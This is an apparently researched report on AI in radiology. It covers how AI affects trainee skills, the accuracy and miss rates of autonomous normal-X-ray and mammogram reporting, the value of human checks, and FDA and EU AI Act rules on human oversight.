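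Residents can also read a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the simulation with written breast cases, residents gave the right BI-RADS rating in 93 of the 150 evaluations that came with a wrong AI estimate. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they still chose the management the AI's estimate suggested. Early-stage residents chose the right management for 92% of cancers when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong, while advanced residents did no worse with wrong estimates.

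The 19.4% figure is uncertain because the residents never answered without an AI estimate, so some of the 18 might have chosen the wrong management anyway. The published counts also conflict. Residents chose the right management in 101 of the 150 evaluations, which means that at least 26 evaluations (17%) combined a wrong rating with the right management. The article reports 4.3%.

Both studies tested residents while they could see the AI's result. Neither followed them long enough to find out how well they learned to read without it.

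### The case that AI can teach

Annemiek Snoeckx, chair of radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, argued at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that AI could weaken or strengthen radiologists' skills. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026) reports her warning that trainees who once learned from their own mistakes may instead confirm the AI's answer and move on. She said AI could also show radiologists subtle disease they would have missed and leave them more time for abnormal images. She called the outcome "a property of how we implement it and teach with it".

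An experiment in school mathematics supports her. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to generative AI did better during practice but worse than a control group once they had to work without it. A version of the AI designed to guide students through the problems largely prevented this harm.

In radiology, small teaching trials show that AI can help people learn:

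- Medical students who trained with AI on 100 cases got better at spotting hip fractures on X-rays, especially those who had started out weakest. In another trial, students practised on only 15 chest X-rays and did no better than a control group. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, which reviews both, suggests that the number of cases and the harder task partly explain the difference.
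- Twelve residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images in one of three ways. Those who studied with AI scored 52 on average, close to the 54 of those taught by an expert and well above the 38 of those who studied alone, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*.

Other studies described as training measured only how well residents did with help. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, residents found 58% of fractures without AI and 77% with it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. They were more accurate with AI and resisted its large errors. But the researchers didn't test them without AI afterwards, so the study can't show whether they learned anything.

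How well trainees learn from AI probably depends on what they find out about the case afterwards. Residents can learn from their own mistakes and the AI's if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's result and then read the definitive report. If they treat the AI's result as the right answer, they will also pick up its mistakes, which *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* calls mis-skilling.

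### Training radiographers for the new role

Radiographers at Vestre Viken said they had received no extra training for deciding where patients should go. Their accounts are good evidence that this training was lacking, but they don't show how many errors this causes. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, students changed their minds more readily than qualified radiographers, which suggests that training matters.

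Fergus Gleeson, a professor at Oxford University Hospitals, told the same congress session that there is little evidence that radiologists are better at reading chest X-rays with AI than other well-trained people who do it for a living. AuntMinnieEurope reports that he is concerned about how those other readers are trained and assessed, and that he expects problems without a national training body, an exam and regular audit.

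Training on AI tools can be brief. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the supplier trained 22 NHS readers, four of them consultant radiographers, as it would for clinical use. They watched a ten-minute video and went through 100 cases showing both the AI's decision and the correct answer. They were already accredited to read mammograms, so they had to learn only about the tool. A radiographer who has never reported X-rays would also have to learn to interpret them.

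Hayes (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, proposes that radiography students practise on images with planted AI errors. The students would find the error, decide whether to override the result and record why. Exams would assess the reasons for an override as well as speed and accuracy. Hayes works for a simulation training company, and acknowledges that the effect of this practice on uncritical acceptance of AI still needs direct study.

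General teaching about AI may not be enough to keep doctors from being misled by its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received correct advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

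### A study that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same people work with and without AI in random order. For X-rays, researchers could first test readers without AI, then randomly assign them to see the AI's result from the start, to see it only after giving their own opinion, or to work without it. All would later read new images without AI, immediately after it was withdrawn and again three months later. A drop in performance would suggest lost skill if it remained at the second test, or a change in habits if it had disappeared by then. With trainees, researchers would compare how much each group improved over several years, because a trainee can get better with AI and still fall behind those who learned without it.

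The study would also have to measure how many of the AI's errors readers catch while it is switched on, which the colonoscopy and CT studies didn't do. Unaided skill matters when the system is down, but a person overseeing the software normally has its result on the screen, and someone who still reads well alone may accept a wrong result.

The number of images needed is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from *p₁* to *p₂*, each test period needs roughly this many X-rays with a fracture:

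n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of fractures that readers find, a study would need about 680 readings of X-rays with fractures in each period. If one X-ray in five shows a fracture, 20 readers would each have to read about 170 X-rays per period, and somewhat more in practice because readings by the same person tend to be similar.

A hospital could collect much of this during routine work by switching the tool off on randomly chosen days, much as the children's hospital in Leipzig did on alternate days. Patients examined on those days would lose any benefit from the tool. This loss is easier to justify for fracture software, whose measured benefit is small, than for breast screening, where AI-supported reading has found more cancers.

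## Can some X-rays be reported with no human reader?

Software can read some X-rays autonomously, meaning that its result takes effect without anyone having interpreted the image. It reports only the X-rays that it scores as normal with high confidence and passes the rest to a radiologist. Companies have been able to sell tools for this in Europe since 2022, but several hospitals that use one still have a radiologist check its reports.

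A tool of this kind separates X-rays it can clear as normal from those a radiologist must read, without making a diagnosis. If it flags a healthy patient's X-ray, a radiologist reads the image as usual, but if it clears one that shows a tumour, nobody is due to look at it. Developers therefore set the threshold to avoid misses and accept many false alarms.

### Where autonomous reading is in use

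ChestLink, a chest X-ray tool from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first to get a European CE mark for autonomous reading, in 2022. By then it had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites where people checked its reports, according to MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*. A new customer first runs ChestLink on old X-rays to see what share it could clear. Oxipit's staff and the hospital's radiologists then check its reports on new patients before it may report alone. The imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

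Most accounts of ChestLink in daily use come from Oxipit itself. At Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania, the tool clears about 80% of chest X-rays taken for occupational health checks, and the examining doctor can finish the check-up immediately. But Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* adds that payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. For cleared X-rays, the radiologist presumably signs after the doctor has acted. At another Lithuanian clinic, in Kaunas, people with a cleared X-ray go home without waiting for a report. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* says the tool can clear 26% of the clinic's chest X-rays, or 40% of the healthy ones.

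Other hospitals still have doctors check ChestLink's results. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 chest X-rays and found that it could clear 15–20% of them. A doctor there still has to validate each result for legal reasons, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. Vestre Viken, the Norwegian trust whose radiographers act on BoneView's results, announced a ChestLink pilot in June 2025. Radiologists review the reports, but the trust told Oxipit (2025) that it eventually wants to end this review.

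Autonomous reading has also reached mammography. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first CE mark for software that reports normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others, and any rollout depends on national guidelines. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening images are normal, so the software could save radiologists a lot of reading (quoted in The Next Web, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). Vara bases its case partly on PRAIM, the large German screening study. However, radiologists in PRAIM still read the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, so the study doesn't show what happens when nobody reads them.

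### Why the share of cleared X-rays is often small

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. They did not know ChestLink's results but could consult each patient's medical history and other scans. The researchers then compared ChestLink with the reports radiologists had written at the time, leaving out 22 reports that were too vague to classify.

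| | ChestLink | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| X-rays with a critical finding recognised | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |
| Normal X-rays recognised | 120 of 429 (28.0%) | 91.8% |

Despite its very high sensitivity, ChestLink correctly cleared only 120 X-rays, or 7.8% of the total. Just 28% of the X-rays were normal, and ChestLink cleared 28% of those (0.28 × 0.28 = 0.078). The share of normal X-rays was low partly because many of the patients were old or ill, and partly because the researchers counted harmless chronic changes and unusual anatomy as abnormal.

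The same multiplication can be applied to other results. The table below adds ChestLink's results on British X-rays, from AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, and a different tool's results on outpatients, from *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024). The second tool looked for X-rays with no disease that needed action, which is a looser test than "normal".

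| Patients | X-rays that are normal | Normal X-rays the tool recognises | All X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 28% | 28% | 7.8% |
| UK inpatients and outpatients | 45% | 26.5% | 12% |
| Outpatients, other tool | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| Kaunas clinic | 65% | 40% | 26% |

Most of the variation comes from differences in patients' health, but that doesn't fully explain the 80% at Šeškinės. Even if all the workers there were healthy, ChestLink would have to recognise at least 80% of normal X-rays, twice the share in Kaunas. Working-age people probably have fewer old scars and other changes that keep the software from classifying an X-ray as normal. The clinic may also use a less strict threshold.

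The gap in sensitivity between 99.1% and 72.3% makes the radiologists look worse than they were. Of the 299 abnormal X-rays that their reports treated as normal, 190 showed only findings with no effect on the patient, which these hospitals don't routinely report. The other 109 showed something that belonged in the report, including 39 with a critical finding. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the researchers considered the comparison meaningless. ChestLink treated 72% of the normal X-rays as possibly abnormal, and a radiologist who did the same could probably match its sensitivity.

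A fairer comparison would cover only the 130 X-rays that ChestLink would have cleared. Ten of these had an abnormality, one of which was critical, a faint shadow from pneumonia. Autonomous reading would have left that patient worse off only if the radiologist had reported the shadow.

### How serious the misses are

Plesner's team then tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,961 patients. The tool's maker had adapted it to give each X-ray a single score for how likely it was to show something worth reporting. This time, X-rays with only trivial findings counted as "unremarkable", so the tool could clear those too. The percentages of unremarkable X-rays come from AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*, and the other columns are calculated from them.

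| Sensitivity setting | Unremarkable X-rays cleared, of 730 | Remarkable X-rays wrongly cleared, of 1,231 | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 | 21% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% lets the tool clear 165 more unremarkable X-rays for 11 more misses, or 15 for each miss. Lowering it again to 98.0% clears only 41 more for another 13 misses, or about three for each. A hospital that wanted to clear a fifth of its X-rays instead of about a sixth would have to accept many more misses for a small gain. One patient in the study, aged 67, had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and sent the patient for a CT scan. The tool flagged the X-ray at 99.9% and 99.0% but would have cleared it at 98.0%.

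To compare the kinds of mistake, the researchers set the tool to miss 158 X-rays, the same number the radiologists had missed in their reports. A chest radiologist graded each miss without knowing who had made it. A miss was critical if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor, checked that someone had acted on the finding, or asked for another scan. The tool's rate of critical misses was 2.2%, twice the radiologists' 1.1%, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. The rates of less serious but still significant misses were similar, at 4.1% for the tool and 3.6% for the radiologists.

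Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's condition, and the software doesn't. If the software missed as many abnormalities as radiologists do, it would therefore do more harm, so it needs higher sensitivity to be as safe. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) notes that the software had fewer critical misses than the radiology reports at the settings in the table. Plesner still wants a trial in routine care before hospitals adopt it widely.

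A patient whose X-ray is correctly reported as normal may still need further tests. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one. In the UK pathway that Nash and colleagues propose, the referring clinician could ask a radiologist to review any X-ray the software has cleared, but would have to realise that the patient may need further tests despite the normal result.

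### How many X-rays it takes to show that serious misses are rare

The British study compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing reports. The software cleared 9,821 X-rays, and in 426 of those cases (4.3%) the clinician had reported an abnormality. Only 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant, which is one in every 655 cleared X-rays. The study treated the clinicians' reports as correct, so these figures leave out any disease that both the clinician and ChestLink missed.

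Whether one in 655 is acceptable depends on the standard. Suppose a hospital will allow at most one serious miss in every 10,000 cleared X-rays. To be 95% confident that the software meets this limit, experts would have to reread 30,000 cleared X-rays and find no serious misses (by the rule of three, which divides 3 by the maximum allowed rate). If they found one, they would have to reread about 47,000 in total, and if they found two, about 63,000.

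The software clears only some of the X-rays, so at the rate in the first Danish study, the hospital would need about 350,000 patients to get 30,000 cleared X-rays. Leiden's radiologists spent three to four minutes on a chest X-ray, so rereading 30,000 would take one person 1,500 to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

The test is also hard to pass. A tool whose true rate of serious misses is one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of reading 30,000 X-rays without one. Even a tool with a tenth of that rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

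None of the published studies comes close to supporting such a claim:

| Study | X-rays cleared | Serious misses found | Highest true rate that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Danish study | 130 | 1 | 1 in 27 |
| Outpatients, other tool | About 2,900 | 0 | 1 in 970 |
| Finnish primary care | At most 3,640 | 0 | 1 in 1,200 |
| UK reports | 9,821 | 15 | 1 in 425 |

The first three rows cover critical findings, and the last covers clinically significant ones, a wider group. The outpatient study found no missed critical findings but about eight missed clinically significant ones. The Finnish figures come from Oxipit (2022), which announced that ChestLink had missed no critical findings on 10,000 X-rays. ChestLink recognised 36.4% of the normal X-rays, so it can't have correctly cleared more than 3,640. The X-rays it passed on to a radiologist can't be used to estimate how often a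 cleared X-ray shows disease.

Radiologists wouldn't meet a standard of one in 10,000 either. In the first Danish study, they treated about 690 X-rays as normal in their reports, and 39 of those, or one in 18, had a critical finding. They had to decide about every X-ray, while ChestLink could pass the hard ones to a radiologist. Still, a hospital that requires one in 10,000 from software is setting a much stricter standard than it has ever set for its staff.

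### Healthy people and a second program

Autonomous reading looks most useful in mass screening of people without symptoms. The largest test on new patients, rather than old X-rays, took place in Moscow in 2024. Three AI products sorted 575,549 preventive chest examinations, although radiologists still interpreted the images. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* reports that the software classed 54.8% as normal and made clinically significant errors in 0.05% of cases. The 0.05% is a share of all the examinations, including the 45% that the software would have sent to a radiologist anyway. Among the 315,491 examinations it cleared, the software made 290 significant misses, or about one in 1,090.

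The miss rate among cleared X-rays can also flatter a poor tool when disease is rare. A review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, includes these two studies of more than a million X-rays each:

| | Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | Indian study |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with an abnormality | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| X-rays cleared | 71.5% | 99.8% |
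| Abnormal X-rays missed | 749 of 19,632 (4%) | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) |
| Misses among cleared X-rays | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two tools look almost equally safe in the last row, but the Indian one missed a third of all abnormal X-rays. Clearing everyone there without reading any X-rays would have been wrong for only one in every 334 people. Judging safety therefore requires both sensitivity and the miss rate among cleared X-rays.

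Vasilev and colleagues, who work for the Moscow centre that ran the city's study, conclude that such tools are ready for clinical practice. They also rate the certainty of the evidence as low, and only two of the 11 studies in their review followed new patients as they came in.

A second program can catch some of the errors a first one makes if an X-ray is cleared only when both find it normal. The reviewers expected this to remove clinically significant errors completely, but most remained in the Moscow team's test. *The Feasibility of Double Automated Reading of Chest Radiographic Screening Results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second product caught 130 (32%) of 411 X-rays that one of the team's three products had wrongly cleared. Some of the 411 had only minor findings, but 290 had clinically significant ones, and the second product missed 216 of those.

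The programs tended to fail on the same X-rays, mostly those with small or faint shadows. One product caught none of the 53 errors it was given to check. If the programs' mistakes had been unrelated, the second would have caught nearly all of the first's, since the team had set every product to the highest possible sensitivity. The team also estimates that adding a second program could reduce the number of cleared X-rays by 15–20%, because any image flagged by either program goes to a radiologist.

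### Tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis screening is the main case in which software may replace the human reader. In 2021, the World Health Organization recommended that programmes could use software in place of a person to read chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over. The software's positive results also take effect without a human reader, but they lead to a laboratory test for the bacteria rather than straight to treatment, so a false alarm results in an unnecessary test, which corrects the error.

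Each programme has to choose a threshold that suits its population and its supply of tests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people X-rayed have tuberculosis. At a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the software would send 3,060 people for testing, including 90 with the disease. A lower threshold, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, would find five more cases but require about 2,000 more tests. A programme with plenty of tests might accept that, but one with few would run out. At either threshold, people with tuberculosis whom the software misses go home untested unless someone acts on their symptoms.

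The alternative also differs from that in a Danish hospital. Where radiologists are scarce, an X-ray without software may get no expert reading at all, so the software has to beat a long delay or no screening, not a specialist. Even Warren Gefter, a retired chest radiologist from the University of Pennsylvania who opposes fully autonomous reading, accepts it for tuberculosis in poor areas with many cases. Gefter said so in a debate at the Radiological Society of North America's congress in December 2025, which Carey describes in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*

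### The dispute among radiologists

Gefter's opponent in the debate was Saurabh Jha, a chest radiologist at the same university, who argued that software should report all chest X-rays. He said that hospitals now use most chest X-rays to monitor patients rather than to diagnose disease. He compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, a data point that no pathologist recounts by hand. For bedside X-rays, he would limit the report to three questions: where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax.

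This suits a patient in intensive care who has an X-ray every morning much better than it does a smoker whose family doctor is worried about a cough. Even Jha's short list is demanding. Audience members pointed out how many kinds of tube and device the software would have to recognise. In the later Danish study, the critical findings that the tool missed at its loosest setting included a catheter that might have entered the wrong vein, which the radiologist's report had also missed.

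Gefter replied that current models aren't accurate or complete enough to read every chest X-ray, and described one that reported an artificial hip on a chest image. Autonomous software would also need continuous, real-time checks for declines in performance, which Gefter said did not yet exist. Vara now sells a system meant to do this, which tracks changes in the mammography equipment and in daily performance signals, and returns a site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. Such signals can show that something has changed, but they can't identify a cancer in a particular mammogram that the software has cleared.

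The two debaters disagreed less than their positions suggest, since Gefter accepted that software is good at identifying normal X-rays. Eun Kyoung Hong, who judged the debate, sided with neither. An informal audience poll suggested that autonomous reading of chest X-rays in general could be 20 years away.

The argument became public in spring 2026, when Mitchell Katz, head of New York's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, proposed that radiologists look at screening mammograms only after AI has flagged them as abnormal. He told a business panel that if regulators allowed it, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." He expected major savings and, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), said AI was better than people at spotting breast cancer.

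Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, answered that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patients being harmed and dying. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reports the exchange, supports Suhail's view, and cites the Stanford research on models that describe X-rays they have never received. That research tested general-purpose models, not the specialised tools used in breast screening, so it has little bearing on the proposal.

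Katz and Suhail both claimed more than the evidence supports. Google's mammography tool found more cancers than the first human reader in the NHS test, which gives Katz some support. But in the MASAI trial, the best evidence for AI in screening, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and nobody can tell from the trial how many cancers those radiologists found on images with low AI scores. Suhail is right that some patients would be harmed without a human reader, but some are already harmed when radiologists miss cancers. A trial would have to establish whether removing the human reader would harm more patients.

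### What a deferring reader adds

Jha also argued that human checks are redundant. Klenske, who covered the debate for the congress's daily bulletin, quotes Jha asking what the point of AI is if a radiologist has to check every chest X-ray. The experiments on deference add a safety concern to this complaint about cost. A radiologist who nearly always agrees with the software is a weak safeguard, and a radiologist's signature may make everyone else feel safer than they are.

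As a rough estimate, suppose the software clears 10,000 chest X-rays and ten of them show serious disease, which is close to the rate in Moscow. Radiographers at Bærum caught a third of BoneView's errors, and mammogram readers found 39% of the cancers that their tool had missed. If radiologists reading the cleared X-rays did about as well, they would find three or four of the ten. At three to four minutes per X-ray, reading all 10,000 would take 500 to 670 hours, or very roughly 170 hours for each patient helped.

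Radiologists in Singapore, however, took only 12 seconds to read a normal chest X-ray when the software had filled in the report. At that speed, the same 10,000 would take 33 hours, or about ten hours for each patient. The check would be quick enough to keep if it caught nearly as much as a careful one, but that seems unlikely for the faint shadows that software tends to miss. The catch rates also come from mammograms and bone X-rays in which errors were far more common. The human check therefore probably has some value, but a department might find more disease by spending those hours on the X-rays that the software did not clear.

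Gefter argues that people and software make different mistakes and can make up for each other's. The Moscow experiment gives this some indirect support, because a second program was a poor substitute for a human reader. A person has to look at the image independently to make up for the software's mistakes.

When no radiologist reports an X-ray, the department also has nothing to compare with the software's result, so it can't look for disagreements. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the cleared X-rays instead, since staff rarely report problems with medical devices unprompted.

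The radiologists' remaining work would also change. Clearing the 130 X-rays in the first Danish study would have raised the share of abnormal X-rays among the rest only from 72% to 78%. In a screening clinic that clears 80% of its X-rays, that share would rise nearly fivefold. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see few normal X-rays will tire faster and become less sure of what normal looks like. They propose mixing some cleared X-rays back into the queue and giving trainees sets of normal ones to practise on.

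Patients seem to want a person involved. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

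## What do regulators require of the human overseer?

Regulators require a human overseer, and usually require that person to be qualified. The rules in the United States, the European Union and the UK set out in some detail who may use X-ray software and what its maker has to prove, but they contain very little about how carefully the user has to look at the image.

Suppose BoneView misses the fracture in the wrist of the woman who fell. A doctor with the authority to report X-rays opens the images, notices that BoneView has drawn no box, looks for five seconds and signs a report saying the wrist is normal. Formally, a human has read the X-ray, but whether the doctor or the hospital has broken a rule depends on the country.

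### The United States: a clinician in every category

The FDA regulates the product and largely leaves the practice of medicine to the states. It affects the reader's role through the product's intended use statement, which describes what the software is for and who will use it. Most X-ray tools reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025.

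The FDA's regulations divide detection, diagnosis and triage software into four categories, each with a different job for the user:

| Category | What the software does | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws attention to possible abnormalities | Interpret the image; the software does not replace a qualified radiologist's review |
| Diagnosis of possible cancer | Assesses a suspicious area that the user has picked out | Make the diagnosis and decide on treatment |
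| Detection and diagnosis | Finds, locates and describes fractures or other abnormalities | Review the whole image and take the patient's history into account |
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to urgent images, without marking a location or removing any image from the queue | Read every image as usual |

BoneView belongs to the third category. The regulations refer mostly to a "clinician" or "clinical user", so the overseer need not be a radiologist. The American College of Radiology (2026) complained to the FDA that makers' descriptions of the user are sometimes ambiguous and do not distinguish the doctor who interprets the image from other staff who handle the result. The College wants the main user to be someone who could interpret the image without the software, which its practice guidance also recommends.

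The College's standard protects patients from users who can't recognise an error. But it could also exclude some of the nurses and junior doctors who gain most from fracture software, because they can't yet read X-rays well without help.

None of the four categories covers software that reports an X-ray by itself. A company would probably have to persuade the FDA to create a new one. The agency created one in 2018 when it authorised software that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a specialist interpreting them. It does not appear to have authorised any autonomous X-ray reader.

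Federal mammography law also requires a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram, and FDA rules require that physician to read at least 960 examinations every two years. Mitchell Katz, the New York hospital chief, has proposed showing radiologists only the mammograms that AI has flagged. His proposal would therefore need a change in mammography law as well as an authorised product.

Some states have added their own rules, though not specifically for X-rays. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, tell their patients, and review AI-created records to the Texas Medical Board's standards. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients about their health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. Neither law specifies what a reviewer must do with the image.

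### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt some new tools in all four categories from 510(k) review. A company would have qualified if it already had one clearance for a tool of this general kind or, if it wanted to sell a new triage tool, for another triage tool. It would have had to monitor each product after sale, make its results exportable, and sell only to sites that trained their staff on it. The training would have had to identify "qualified end users", defined much as the American College of Radiology would like.

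Harrison.ai bases its case on unmet patient need. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says AI assists with about 1% of American diagnostic radiology tasks and cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company has clearances for 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans, but it promotes systems that check for more than 100 at once. A longer list of findings would help the overseer in one respect, because readers using a system with a short list have to remember everything it doesn't check for.

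The FDA refused the petition for an exemption on 1 April 2026. It argued that one clearance doesn't prove a company can develop the next tool properly, since a tool that finds lesions needs different testing from one that scores a lesion the doctor has already found. The petition also gave the agency no way to assess each company's monitoring plan. According to Carey, most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption.

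Over several years, the FDA put every application for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, for reasons that included problems in performance testing. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA cites this as proof that experienced companies still make mistakes that a review catches, while Harrison.ai cites it as a sign that the FDA asks for the wrong evidence. The holds don't settle the disagreement, because they show only that the applications fell short of the FDA's standard, not whether the products would have harmed anyone.

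The petition also argued that radiologists readily detect changes in the software that could affect safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this because a radiologist often doesn't know whether a result is right until after a misdiagnosis, and may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram. The experiments on deference support the FDA's position, as does the difficulty of spotting errors that the reader and the software share.

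Harrison.ai still wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, instead of studies that compare doctors' readings with and without it. It argues that clinicians routinely verify the AI's recommendations. The American College of Radiology similarly suggested that the FDA could rely on the software's own accuracy if every user is required to be able to read images without AI.

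That would remove the only test in American device rules of how people behave with the tool. In Budapest, BoneView alone found more fractures than radiologists who had access to it, and in Munich four commercial tools failed to make radiologists consistently more accurate. A test of the software alone would not have shown either result. Studies with readers are also imperfect, because a tool can pass by improving the average reading even if it makes readers worse at finding what it misses.

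The radiologists whom the College consulted objected, more practically, that less FDA review would leave hospitals to check the products themselves, which nobody pays them to do. Large hospitals might manage this, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

As an alternative, the FDA pointed Harrison.ai to predetermined change control plans, which let a company describe updates in advance and then make them without a new application each time. These plans suit software that improves often, but they also give the overseer updates to keep track of.

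### Draft reports and breakthrough designation

Report-drafting tools are at an earlier stage. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text for a radiologist to approve. Another developer, Cognita, received the designation in 2026. The FDA gives it to promising devices for serious diseases to speed up their development and review. A company with the designation must still show that its product is safe and effective before selling it for routine use, because the designation is not clearance.

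When the FDA does review a tool that drafts radiology reports, it will have to decide what a radiologist must do to approve a draft. Its existing categories cover tools that produce marks, scores and alerts, which a reader can accept or reject one at a time. If "final approval" only means reading the draft and signing it, the radiologist could comply without looking for findings the draft left out.

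### The European Union: who checks depends on what the maker sells

Under European device law, the human's role depends on the purpose the maker intended for the software. BoneView's CE mark covers helping a person decide, so a hospital that let it decide alone would be using it outside that purpose. ChestLink has a CE mark for reporting some normal X-rays autonomously. Device law therefore doesn't require a human to read every X-ray, if the maker has certified the software to work without one.

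A separate EU directive on radiation protection makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including evaluating the result. National law defines who counts as a practitioner. A CE mark lets a company sell a product across the EU but doesn't override each country's rules on who may report an X-ray. These rules may be partly why some hospitals still have a doctor validate ChestLink's reports, although its CE mark doesn't require it.

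The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties for "high-risk" systems beyond those in medical device law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess under device law. This covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software.

Article 14 of the Act requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This last requirement is modest, and nobody has shown that such awareness helps readers catch more errors.

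Article 26 applies to the hospital, which is a "deployer" under the Act. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital in an EU country that gave radiographers a new role without extra training, as radiographers at Vestre Viken described, could find this requirement hard to meet. "Support" might well include enough time to read the images, though the article doesn't mention time.

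For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for X-rays.

### Why the oversight duties may arrive late

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them, and the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), confirms the new date of 2 August 2028. It also keeps medical devices in the high-risk class. Only machinery moved to the lighter regime, where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly.

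Many products already in use will have longer to comply. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a tool before the 2028 date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. The exemption covers "operators", which in the Act includes deployers, so a hospital using an older tool would also be exempt from Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the deadline for a public hospital could depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

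The oversight duties could also shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where the AI Act's requirements can be limited because device law already gives equal protection. It may limit Article 14, which requires makers to build software that a person can oversee, but not Article 26, which requires hospitals to appoint a competent overseer. Device law requires makers to reduce the risk of errors in use, and they could argue that this already covers automation bias. If the Commission agreed, hospitals would still have to appoint an overseer, but makers would no longer have a separate duty to design software for oversight.

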